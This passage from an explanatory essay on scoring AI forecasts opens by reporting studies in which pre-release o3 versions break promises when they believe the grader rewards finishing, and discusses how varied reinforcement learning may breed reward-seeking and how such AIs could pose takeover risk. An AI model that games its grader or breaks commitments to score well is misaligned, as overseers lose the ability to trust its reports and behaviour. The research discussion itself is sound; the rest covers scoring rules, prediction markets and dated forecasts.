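| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change in belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one. But the late version already broke promises at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do that. They showed that it would mostly keep its promises if it thought the grader wanted it to.

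These results come from coding tasks and from versions of o3 that had not been through safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves. The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to protect some other aim. The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

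Defenders of the claim could say that Olmo had too little reinforcement learning, or that the documents didn't change its beliefs enough. Either might be true, and anyone can check by training Olmo further or asking it what graders prefer. That makes this disagreement much easier to settle than the one over alien drives, where neither side has proposed a measurement.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

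A trait can spread in training without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form,

change in the trait's frequency = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose half of a model's answers show some trait, and 60 per cent of those answers are rewarded, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The covariance between trait and reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.05, and the average reward is 0.5, so the trait's frequency rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, to 60 per cent. This assumes that training makes answers more common in exact proportion to their reward, which real methods do only roughly. In the paper's small simulation, a trait that was correlated with good answers but did not affect the reward spread as the equation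 predicted, and a negatively correlated trait declined. If no answer showed the trait at the start, it could not spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. The team hopes these measurements will help researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. One such argument, a hypothesis in *Physics of RL*, is that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. One reason to expect this is that a habit suited to one kind of task is reinforced only on that kind, while attention to the grader can be reinforced on all of them. If a developer divides 10,000 training steps evenly among ten kinds of task, each specialised habit gets 1,000 steps of practice. With 1,000 kinds, each gets only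 ten, but a habit that works everywhere can still benefit from all 10,000.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to express the hypothesis as a scaling law. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting frequency multiplies the required variety by a roughly constant factor.

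The prediction can be tested without a date. A team could train two copies of one model with the same compute, one on ten kinds of task and the other on a thousand, and measure how far each favors what the grader rewards. If the more varied training didn't increase reward-seeking over several repetitions, the prediction would be wrong for that model. It could fail because other habits also work on every kind of task, such as careful reasoning and, provided that graders reward it, trying to work out what the user wants.

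### What these results could say about extinction

The extinction thesis holds only if training produces aims that developers didn't intend, developers fail to remove those aims, and the aims lead a superintelligence to kill everyone. The experiments test only the early steps in this sequence.

| Possible result | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking grows with reinforcement learning in most models | Training often produces unintended aims | Whether safety training removes them |
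| More varied training increases it at the same compute | Researchers can predict which unintended aim will emerge | Whether the prediction holds for far more capable AI |
| It doesn't grow in most models | This route to unintended aims is uncommon | Whether training produces other unintended aims |
| Safety training removes it, and it stays away in more capable models | Developers can correct problems as they go | Whether this still works once an AI could take over |

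The result in the second row would support the claim that developers don't get what they intend, but it would count against the claim that an AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict. A high score is a fairly ordinary and foreseeable aim for a model, so developers might be able to plan for it.

That aim would not necessarily be fatal. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, AIs that pursue reward or something similar are easier to defend against at first than AIs that secretly plan to take power. Copies of such a model generally don't share a goal, since each cares only about the score for its own actions, and modest concessions would satisfy many of them. But Redwood expects an enormous risk of losing control if such AIs become wildly superhuman. The problem could last that long because, according to Højmark's team, a reward-seeker that correctly guesses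 what the grader wants gets a full score, so training doesn't correct it.

The thesis as Yudkowsky and Soares word it is compatible with every result in the table. A believer could still say in advance how much each result would change their confidence. Someone who puts the thesis at 95 per cent might say that lasting success with safety training would lower this to 80. If they give that success a 20 per cent chance, then to be consistent they must raise their confidence to almost 99 per cent if it doesn't happen.

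## How to score forecasts that carry conditions

If nobody ever builds superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast will be void. Many other conditional forecasts about AI could also become void, and some that don't will stay open for decades. Forecasters can still learn something from them, but the scoring method matters, because some obvious methods reward the wrong people.

### The void rule and what it costs

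The usual rule is to score a forecast if its condition comes true and void it otherwise. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) illustrates this with two forecasts about Alphabet, Google's parent company. Forecasters gave Alphabet a 56 per cent chance of falling below a market value of $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5 per cent of the search market, and a 44 per cent chance if it didn't. If Bing falls short and Alphabet still falls below $1 trillion, Metaculus voids the 56 per cent forecast and scores the 44 per cent one, which gets a Brier score of (0.44 − 1)² = 0.31.

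Asking for one forecast if the condition is met and another if it isn't guarantees that one of them can be scored. If the condition is unlikely, though, that will usually be the less interesting forecast, the one for when the condition isn't met.

Voiding forecasts whose conditions aren't met can leave few to score. If someone makes 50 conditional forecasts and each condition has a 10 per cent chance of coming true, five forecasts will get a score on average. If the conditions are independent, there is an 11 per cent chance that two or fewer will.

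Five scored forecasts are weak evidence of skill. Suppose one forecaster gives 70 per cent to outcomes that have a 70 per cent chance, and another always says 50 per cent. The first gets the better average Brier score about 92 per cent of the time over 50 forecasts, but only 53 per cent of the time over five, where the two tie another 31 per cent of the time.

The rule also lets forecasters protect their records by making bold claims with conditions that will probably never be met, while keeping a good average from a few safe forecasts. Readers should therefore check how many forecasts were voided before they look at the average score of the rest.

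### Scoring the condition and the outcome together

A forecaster who also gives a probability for the condition always gets some score. The log score combines the two parts neatly. It penalises a forecaster by

penalty = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

so an event that the forecaster gave 50 per cent costs one bit, and one given 25 per cent costs two. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule. The probability that condition C and outcome O both happen is P(C) × P(O|C), and logarithms turn products into sums:

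−log₂ P(C and O) = −log₂ P(C) − log₂ P(O|C)

Suppose a forecaster gives the condition a 10 per cent chance, and the outcome a 20 per cent chance if the condition comes true.

| What happens | Probability given | Total penalty | From the condition | From the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition fails | 90% | 0.15 bits | 0.15 | 0 |
| Condition comes true, outcome doesn't | 8% | 3.64 bits | 3.32 | 0.32 |
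| Both come true | 2% | 5.64 bits | 3.32 | 2.32 |

With the log score, the outcome part is zero when the condition fails, so the void rule follows from the arithmetic.

The split also shows which part of a forecast was wrong. Most participants in the 2025 biosecurity study badly misjudged when AI would match the best virologists. A log score on that timing would have penalised them for the error without affecting the score for their forecast of the resulting risk.

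The Brier score has no such identity. If both events happen, the forecaster above scores 0.96 on the joint forecast, but 0.81 on the condition and 0.64 on the outcome when these are scored separately. Anyone who combines the separate scores has to choose how to weight them. The log score, however, gives an infinite penalty for even one forecast of 0 per cent if the event happens.

### Called-off bets

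Traders can apply the void rule to money through a called-off bet, in which everyone gets their stake back if the condition fails. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives an example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. A contract costs $0.12 and is conditional on Dynomight revealing their real name. If they do, it pays $1 if Dynomight comes out against the sweetener aspartame by 2027. If Dynomight is still pseudonymous at the end of 2027, the buyer gets the $0.12 back.

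The buyer's expected profit on such a contract is

P(C) × (P(O|C) − price)

A trader's expected profit is zero when the price equals the conditional probability, however unlikely the condition is. People therefore read the price as an estimate of P(O|C). But traders have little reason to correct a wrong price when P(C) is small. If the price is 12 cents, someone who thinks it should be 20 expects to make 8 cents if the condition is certain, but only 0.8 cents if it has a 10 per cent chance. They also have to leave their money in the market until the condition is settled.

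The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system that uses conditional markets to make decisions. A government would open one market for each policy, adopt the policy with the best predicted outcome, and void the markets on the others. This requires prices that reflect each policy's effects.

### A price that reflects correlation

One crux from the study by McCaslin and colleagues was whether an AI system will be shut down before 2050 because it sought power. Traders in Manifold's prediction market *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human* put the chance of extinction from AI at 45 per cent if this happens and 13 per cent if it doesn't. Hardly anyone had traded, so the prices are poor evidence about extinction, but they illustrate the problem. Someone who read them as cause and effect would conclude that shutting down a power-seeking AI more than triples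 the risk.

The prices could be exactly right even if a shutdown makes everyone safer. Suppose that AI systems are prone to seek power in 480 of 1,000 equally likely futures, which makes both a shutdown and extinction more likely. These invented numbers give Manifold's prices:

| Kind of future | Futures with a shutdown | Extinctions | Futures without one | Extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI prone to seek power | 360 | 180 (50%) | 120 | 78 (65%) |
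| AI not prone to seek power | 40 | 0 | 480 | 0 |
| All | 400 | 180 (45%) | 600 | 78 (13%) |

In dangerous futures, where AI is prone to seek power, a shutdown lowers the risk of extinction from 65 to 50 per cent. In other futures it makes no difference. If a shutdown worked equally well in every dangerous future, shutting down an AI in all 1,000 futures would lead to 240 extinctions, compared with 312 if it were never done, so the overall risk would fall from 31 to 24 per cent. The prices make a shutdown look harmful because 90 per cent of the futures with a shutdown are dangerous, compared with 20 per cent of those without.

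The 45 per cent would still be the right figure for a bystander who knows only that a developer has just shut down a power-seeking AI, and it misleads only a developer who is deciding whether to shut one down.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* has a similar example about Hillary Clinton's election and a nuclear attack on the United States. Whether Kim Jong-un still led North Korea affected the chances of both, so the two were correlated although neither caused the other. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe a case where the outcome affects whether the condition is met. A forecaster convinced that mask mandates save lives might still predict more Covid-19 deaths if a government introduces one, because governments are most likely to do so when many people are dying.

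Forecasters can sometimes solve the problem by writing the common cause into the condition. In the example above, they would compare the two cases *given that AI systems are prone to seek power*, and get 50 per cent with a shutdown and 65 per cent without one. This works only if they know the common cause and someone can measure it.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can also affect the event it is about. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls a forecast correct if it matches the probabilities that hold once the forecaster has announced it. Sometimes no forecast can be correct. In the paper's simplified Covid-19 example, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50 per cent, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50 per cent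 therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many.

A forecaster can avoid this problem by making two conditional forecasts, one of many cases without social distancing and one of few cases with it. Both remain true whatever policymakers do after reading them.

This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the policy. If the forecast also frightened people into staying at home, cases might fall without any official distancing, and the condition would have to cover private behaviour too. The AI Futures Project's assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development works similarly, since the project's own warnings could help cause a slowdown.

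Boeken's team calls a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right for every condition that can still occur once people have heard it, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the conditions that can no longer occur. Policymakers who act on the pair of forecasts above will always impose distancing, so events can test only the forecast of few cases. The forecaster could have greatly exaggerated what would happen without distancing, and no data would reveal it.

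A forecaster who cares only about the score can exploit this. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, who studied how to reward experts for advising on decisions. In a version of this example, a manager with two projects picks the one with the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50 per cent for project A and 25 per cent for project B.

| | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Manager picks | Expected Brier score |
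|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | 50% | 25% | A | 0.25 |
| Dishonest forecaster | 20% | 25% | B | 0.19 |

The dishonest forecaster gets the better score by steering the manager to the worse project. Project B's result is easier to predict than a coin toss, and the false forecast for project A is never scored because nobody carries that project out. Boeken's team proves that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this kind of manipulation in general, even when a correct conditional forecast exists.

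The team offers two remedies. One is to pay the forecaster according to how well the manager's choice turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. If success is worth 1, the forecaster earns 0.5 on average by being honest and 0.25 by telling the lie. A bonus that is always smaller than 0.25 can't make up the difference, so the forecaster still does better by being honest. But to set the bonus, the manager has to know roughly how much the projects' chances of success differ.

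The other remedy removes the advantage of easy questions. If p is the true chance and f the forecast, then

expected Brier score = (p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The second term depends only on how hard the result is to predict. It is 0.25 for project A and 0.19 for project B, and this difference is the forecaster's only reason to lie. Subtracting an estimate of the term removes the incentive to steer the manager, but a false forecast about the untried project still goes unpunished. The estimate requires at least two results under each condition that occurs. A company that launches many similar products might have enough results, but nobody will have enough for the first superintelligence.

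### Choosing at random

Decision markets, which use conditional prices to make a choice, have the same weakness. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets give developer A a 60 per cent chance and developer B an 80 per cent chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70 and 80.

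If the expert only corrects A's price, B still gets the job, so the market on A is void and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's price below 70 per cent, the manager hires A and the expert profits from having corrected A's price. The expert loses nothing on the false trade on B, because that market is now void.

Othman and Sandholm had shown that no scoring rule can make each trade honest if the manager simply hires the candidate with the best price. Chen and colleagues extended this to any method of choosing that leaves some option with no chance at all. They also found a way out, which is to choose at random, give every option some chance, and pay

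score / chance that the manager picked this option

Suppose the manager has a 95 per cent chance of hiring the favourite and a 5 per cent chance of hiring the other candidate. A trade on the other candidate then counts 20 times as much, but only in the one case in 20 when that candidate is hired. The expert's average profit from each market is therefore the same whoever is the favourite, so the expert gains nothing by steering the manager's choice.

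*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a practical use. Researchers want forecasts of whether many scientific studies would hold up if repeated, but can repeat only a few. If each study has a 5 per cent chance of selection, traders on the selected studies get 20 times the usual payoff. This gives them a reason to forecast every study carefully, including the 95 per cent that nobody will repeat.

Random choice also prevents misleading correlations. Nothing that affects the outcome can affect a coin toss, so the gap between the conditional prices reflects what the choice causes. Robin Hanson makes this point about futarchy in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a reply to Dynomight. Active Site's laboratory trial chose at random which beginners could use AI, so the difference between the forecast success rates with and without AI was a forecast of AI's effect.

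To keep forecasters honest, the manager must sometimes take an option that looks worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that making this rarer makes the payments more erratic and increases the most the manager could lose. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, the multiplier on payments is 1,000. Some choices are also too important to leave to chance. For example, no government would decide at random whether to allow the training of superintelligence, even if the odds heavily favored one option.

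### Scoring forecasts that are still open

An unfinished wait can provide evidence about a forecast. Suppose two people forecast how long an open-weight model, which anyone can download, will take to match a test score first reached by a closed one. The wait starts when the closed model gets the score, so the forecast needs no calendar date. One forecaster expects a short wait and gives 60 per cent to the first year, 30 per cent to the second and 10 per cent to anything longer. The other gives 30, 30 and 40 per cent to the same periods.

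Open models have since matched two of the three scores, but the third has gone unmatched for two years so far. The scorer can grade each forecaster on the third by the probability they gave to a wait longer than two years.

| Test | Result so far | Penalty, expects short waits | Penalty, expects longer waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matched in the first year | 0.74 bits | 1.74 bits |
| 2 | Matched in the second year | 1.74 bits | 1.74 bits |
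| 3 | Unmatched after two years | 3.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
| Total | | 5.80 bits | 4.80 bits |

The forecaster who expects short waits is behind by one bit when the unresolved third test is included, but would be ahead by one bit if it were left out. Dropping open cases tends to favour people who expect things to happen soon, since the long waits are the ones still open. The scorer should also fix the date of the check in advance, or a supporter of either forecaster could choose a date that favours their side.

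Under the log score, this penalty accumulates year by year. The forecaster who expects short waits gave the third test a 40 per cent chance of lasting through the first year and, if it did, a 25 per cent chance of lasting through the second. The penalties for those forecasts are 1.32 and 2 bits, for a total of 3.32. A forecast of a long wait is therefore a series of one-year conditional forecasts, each of which can be scored when its year ends.

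Forecasts of which of two events, A or B, will come first are harder to score, because years in which neither happens may not show which is more likely to be first. For each year, forecasters can give the probabilities that A comes first in that year, that B does, and that neither happens. Suppose someone gives a slow takeoff a 2 per cent chance each year and a fast one a 1 per cent chance, as long as neither has happened. Under the log score, a year with neither adds 0.04 bits to the penalty, and ten such years add 0.44. If a slow takeoff comes in the eleventh year, that year adds 5.64 bits, of which 5.06 are for the timing and 0.58 for the order.

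A rival who gives a slow takeoff 20 per cent each year and a fast one 10 per cent has the same view of which will come first, two to one in favour of slow. After ten years with neither, this forecaster loses 5.1 bits, all for expecting a takeoff too soon. The view about order can't be scored until one of the two happens. Waiting provides evidence about the order only for forecasters whose odds between the two depend on how long the wait lasts.

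Markets can reward people for a long-range forecast before it resolves. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a hypothetical bet that the world will warm by at least 2 degrees between 2021 and 2121. A trader who expects 0.05 degrees a year buys at 50 cents. After ten years of warming at that rate, others are more convinced and the price has risen to 80 cents, so the trader sells for a profit of 30 cents.

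This works only if information arrives gradually. A trader who expects AI to look harmless until it kills everyone can't count on the price rising in time. The profit also comes from other traders changing their minds, which they might do for bad reasons.

### Rescoring with the actual inputs

A strict void rule wastes forecasts whose conditions nearly came true. Climate scientists have a better method for such cases. A climate model predicts how much the world will warm for a given forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate. Modelers must also assume how forcing will grow, which depends on economies and governments as well as physics.

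Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections from past decades against what happened up to 2017. The assumed forcing was significantly too strong or too weak in eight of them. The team compared the projections with observations in two ways, first by warming over time and then by warming per unit of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

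Forcing is measured in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. The formula therefore gives the warming per doubling that each projection implies, whatever forcing path it used.

| Comparison | Consistent with observations | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 7 |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 14 | 3 |

The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen's team. Its middle scenario, which the team considered perhaps the most plausible, overestimated warming by about 54 per cent. But it also overestimated the growth in forcing by 27 per cent, mainly because it assumed too much methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives an overestimate of about 21 per cent in warming per unit of forcing, which is within the margin of error.

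A fair correction must be able to lower a forecast's score as well as raise it. Five of the seven failed projections passed after the correction, but Mitchell's 1970 projection, which had passed before, failed. It had predicted the temperature well because two errors cancelled out. It overestimated how strongly the climate responds, partly because it left out the time the oceans take to warm, and it included no influence except carbon dioxide.

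The improvement from 10 to 14 also looks larger than it is. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average score was 0.69 both before and after the correction. For several of the oldest models, the margins of error were much wider after the correction, which made it easier for their projections to count as consistent.

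The method fails when the actual inputs are too far from the assumed ones. In Hansen's lowest scenario, forcing stopped growing after 2000. The climate keeps warming for some time after forcing levels off, so dividing warming by forcing made the response look stronger than it was. That projection failed even after the correction, while the middle scenario from the same model passed. A forecaster has to say beforehand how large a mismatch the correction can handle, and void the forecast if the mismatch is larger.

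Rescoring works well for climate because researchers can estimate forcing without looking at the model's predictions. Cotra's biological anchors forecast is harder to rescore because her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which researchers infer from how well AI systems perform, and that performance is close to what she was forecasting. The pace multiplier for AI 2027 is even less independent of the results, since it stretches the timetable to fit them. It can show how late the scenario is running, but not that the scenario's account of causes was right.

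### Scoring forecasters against each other

No correction makes it possible to score a forecast on a question that will never have an answer. To estimate the effect of a mask mandate, Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to suppose that a government introduces it immediately, with everything else unchanged. This removes the misleading correlation, but nobody can observe the same country both with and without the mandate.

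Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups and score each person by how close they come to the other group's median. Someone who believes the other group is careful and honest should expect its median to be near the truth, so an honest best guess is also the best prediction of that median.

The team tested this in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers, such as Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of the month. It randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a superforecaster panel, and the third had its winners drawn by lottery. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the lottery group's average error,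 so lower is better.

| Reward | Error in the central estimate | Error across the whole range given |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |

Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those under ordinary scoring on central estimates and slightly less accurate on the whole range (p = .03). Both groups beat the lottery group. This is good evidence that people try as hard to match a respected panel as to match the facts. But the panel could be expected to forecast oil prices well three weeks ahead, so the experiment can't show that a panel would be right about the next century.

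Several things can go wrong when there are no facts to score forecasts against. Karger's team imagines Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, with a prize if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each shared answer is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. If everybody knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and expects careful people to reach the same answer, only 500 million remains stable.

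Private knowledge is another difficulty, because a forecaster who has read an important article that the others probably missed scores best by ignoring it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 per cent. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so organisers need to keep the teams anonymous.

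The choice of panel may matter most for forecasts about AI risk. In the conditional trees study, superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25 per cent on average and experts put it at 17 per cent. An expert scored on predicting the superforecasters' answer would do best to report something near 0.25 per cent without believing it, so the score would measure the expert's knowledge of superforecasters.

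A self-resolving market tries to make the target better informed than the people it judges. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the true answer, because the person who made it had the most information. Each earlier forecaster earns

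r × log₂(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

where q is their forecast, q₀ is the one just before it and r is the last one. Suppose someone moves the forecast from 40 to 60 per cent. If the market closes at 70 per cent, they earn 0.23 bits, and if it closes at 30 per cent they lose the same amount.

Earlier forecasters have an incentive to mislead the last one, who reads everything they wrote. The design therefore pays the final few participants a flat fee and scores only the earlier ones, whose influence later information should have diluted. If a market needs five flat-fee participants and its organisers want about 20 scored ones, it should have a 1/25 (4 per cent) chance of closing after each forecast.

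Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then each person's best strategy as long as the others are honest. Everyone could still copy the first forecast, but they would all earn nothing because nobody would improve on anyone else. The proof assumes that participants reason perfectly, that their private information is independent once the true answer is given, and that they have a common prior, meaning they would all agree if they had the same information.

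There is little evidence that markets settled at their own prices work in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which its organisers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. Those prices were right about 75 per cent of the time, but the traders had expected the market to settle on the replication results, so they had good reason to forecast those results. The same review warns that if people know a market will settle on its own price, it is a bubble with no fundamental value. Srinivasan's team considers real tests the most important next step.

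*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that the design needs the common prior to keep people honest. This is a serious obstacle for AI risk. Robert Aumann proved that people with a common prior can't keep disagreeing if they know each other's probabilities and know that they all know them. After eight weeks of debate in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the medians of the sceptics and the concerned participants still differed by a factor of more than 100. A self-resolving market on the same question would pay the sceptics if it happened to close after a sceptic's forecast, and the concerned participants if it closed after one of theirs.

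## Conditions compared with dates, and how to write a forecast that uses both

Scoring rules need results, and the eight cases discussed so far have produced very unequal numbers of them.

| Forecast | Tied to | Who controls or measures that | Tested so far? | Main way to escape refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws for loss | Training compute | Developers buy it and record it | Yes, many times | Blame the training run or a change of recipe |
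| Biological anchors | Compute needed with 2020 methods | Developers buy compute; researchers estimate algorithmic progress | The growth path, yes; the requirement, hardly | Choose another rate for converting new methods into old ones |
| AI 2027 | A dated sequence of events | Its own team grades it, partly with outside data | Early stages only | Lower the pace multiplier |
| Slow or fast takeoff | Which doubling of world output comes first | Statistics offices | No | Measure output differently |
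| "Method M will never do task T" | A kind of AI system | Developers know how they built it; critics judge the task | Yes, and several claims failed | Deny that the system used M or really did T |
| Conditional trees | Events due by 2030, 2050 or 2070 | Resolution rules; no one controls the events | Not yet | Say that something else changed one's mind |
| Biological risk after an AI test | A test score or trial result | Evaluators | The conditions, yes; the outbreak risk, no | Say that the test measured the wrong thing |
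| "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | Superintelligence built with current methods | There is no agreed measure | No | Say that the AI isn't superintelligent yet |

Being able to repeat a trial cheaply does more to make a forecast easy to test than having a date. Scaling laws have no date, but developers can test them whenever they pay for a training run. The biological anchors model and AI 2027 both give years, yet their most important claims remain untested. The forecasts with the largest stakes can't be tested through repeated trials because they concern events that can happen only once.

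Most of the escapes in the last column involve changing a definition or a measurement after the result. A deadline prevents only the excuse "not yet", which is available for nearly every forecast in the table.

### What dates give

A date guarantees that a forecast will come due. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 forecasts it has graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if a partial hit counts as half.

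A record of this length begins to show which topics forecasters predict well. Forecasts made up to 2024 scored 75 per cent on what the AI industry would do, but only 38 per cent each on investment and geopolitics, with partial hits counted as half. The last two topics had only four forecasts each, so the difference could be luck. A single forecast can also change a year's score considerably. The best year, 2019, scored 75 per cent on six forecasts, and one more miss in place of a hit would have lowered that to 58 per cent.

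The forecasters say they prefer to predict unlikely events, so being right 48 per cent of the time might be an excellent result. But they don't publish probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they expected to be right 30 per cent or 80 per cent of the time. Someone who predicted only that nothing unusual would happen could easily get a higher score.

State of AI Report also grades its own forecasts. It gives a reason for every verdict, so readers can disagree, and some of the hits listed in *AI predictions for 2027* look generous. One forecast said that small image models would match the best accuracy of 2021, which was 90.88 per cent, with a tenth of the parameters. The report counted it as a hit because a Google model "almost matched" that accuracy, with 89.53 per cent and about a fifth of the parameters. Another forecast counted as a hit said that a large AI company would acquire a chip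 company, which the next edition broadened to "acquires or builds". If both were counted as misses, the hit rate would be 45 per cent.

When several groups forecast the same dated questions, people can compare their accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts of AI test scores that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated, while a group of superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters were still forecasting scores that were too low. Nobody can yet compare the accuracy of forecasts about when AGI will arrive.

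Dates also help people plan. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. A government can learn what to build from the forecast "if AI displaces many office workers, they will need retraining", but not when to start. Suppose a programme takes three years to build, and mass layoffs have a 30 per cent chance of coming within three years. A government that starts today would still have a 30 per cent chance of being late.

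### Rodney Brooks and "no earlier than"

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight on 1 January 2018, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks (2019) explained his labels in the first review. "BY 2021" means something will happen by 2021. "NET 2021" ("no earlier than") means it won't happen before 2021. "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") means it won't happen before 2050.

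A NET (no earlier than) prediction is correct if the event comes in the stated year, fifty years later or never, so a careless forecaster could build a nearly perfect record by giving NET dates for things no one is close to doing. For example, Brooks gave NET 2027 for electric cars reaching 30 per cent of American car sales. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 per cent. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, Brooks counts the prediction as correct but calls the date "probably wildly optimistic". He acknowledges this weakness, and in 2019 he planned a separate colour for correct NET predictions whose events still hadn't happened years later.

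How much a NET date tells readers therefore depends on what other people expected. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them were due by 2025, and by Brooks's count none has come true. Given those expectations, his 2018 forecast of "not before 2025" for driverless taxis in ten cities was bold, and he deserves more credit for it than the format alone would give him.

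A forecast with both a "no earlier than" (NET) date and a "by" (BY) date rules out more outcomes than a forecast with only one of them. Brooks expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week no earlier than 2022 but by 2026. He was right that this would not happen before 2022, but 2026 was too early.

By mid-2026 Brooks had settled every prediction dated before 2030, and 19 remained open, five of them marked NIML ("not in my lifetime"). He settled seven predictions before their dates arrived. One was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. He expected Waymo, the leading company, to be in ten cities by the end of 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027. Settling this prediction early is reasonable, but a forecaster who does so needs to reopen it if the expansion happens.

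### What a date can hide

A sound idea with the wrong date looks the same in the record as a bad idea. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year. The report graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. It made a similar mistake in 2023, when it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year.

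The paper accepts these misses on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". That is too strong, because a scaling law has no date and can still be proved wrong within months. The standard is right for an investor or a minister who has to act in a particular year. But for someone trying to learn how trade wars develop, the 2019 miss was misleading, because the predicted direction was right.

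A forecast can also miss its date because of events unrelated to the idea behind it. Blue Origin, one of only two companies that could have met Brooks's 2026 date for tourist flights, paused them for two years to concentrate on landing people on the Moon. Brooks attributes this to a new head of NASA who welcomed competition for the landing contract. The missed date is therefore weak evidence about whether frequent flights were technically possible.

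A forecast can come true by luck. In 2018 Brooks predicted that the agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models, which became famous around the start of that window, as fulfilling the prediction, but admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea that it would be language models. Whether they fulfil it is debatable, because language models are a form of deep learning.

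A forecast can also come true even when much of what people thought it implied does not. The State of AI Report predicted that a major conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an "AI Scientist". According to the report, a paper by a system from Sakana AI scored high enough in a workshop's review to be accepted, and its makers then withdrew it as agreed beforehand. This was a milestone, but one workshop paper doesn't show how much research AI can do.

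Many dated forecasts contain unstated conditions. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* recommends asking whether a date assumes that no catastrophe comes first, whether it refers to when something becomes feasible or when it happens, and whether it allows for people slowing AI down for safety reasons. Two people who both say "2030" may differ on all three. Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by stating their assumptions, as Lifland and colleagues do about deliberate slowdowns.

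### What conditions give and what they cost

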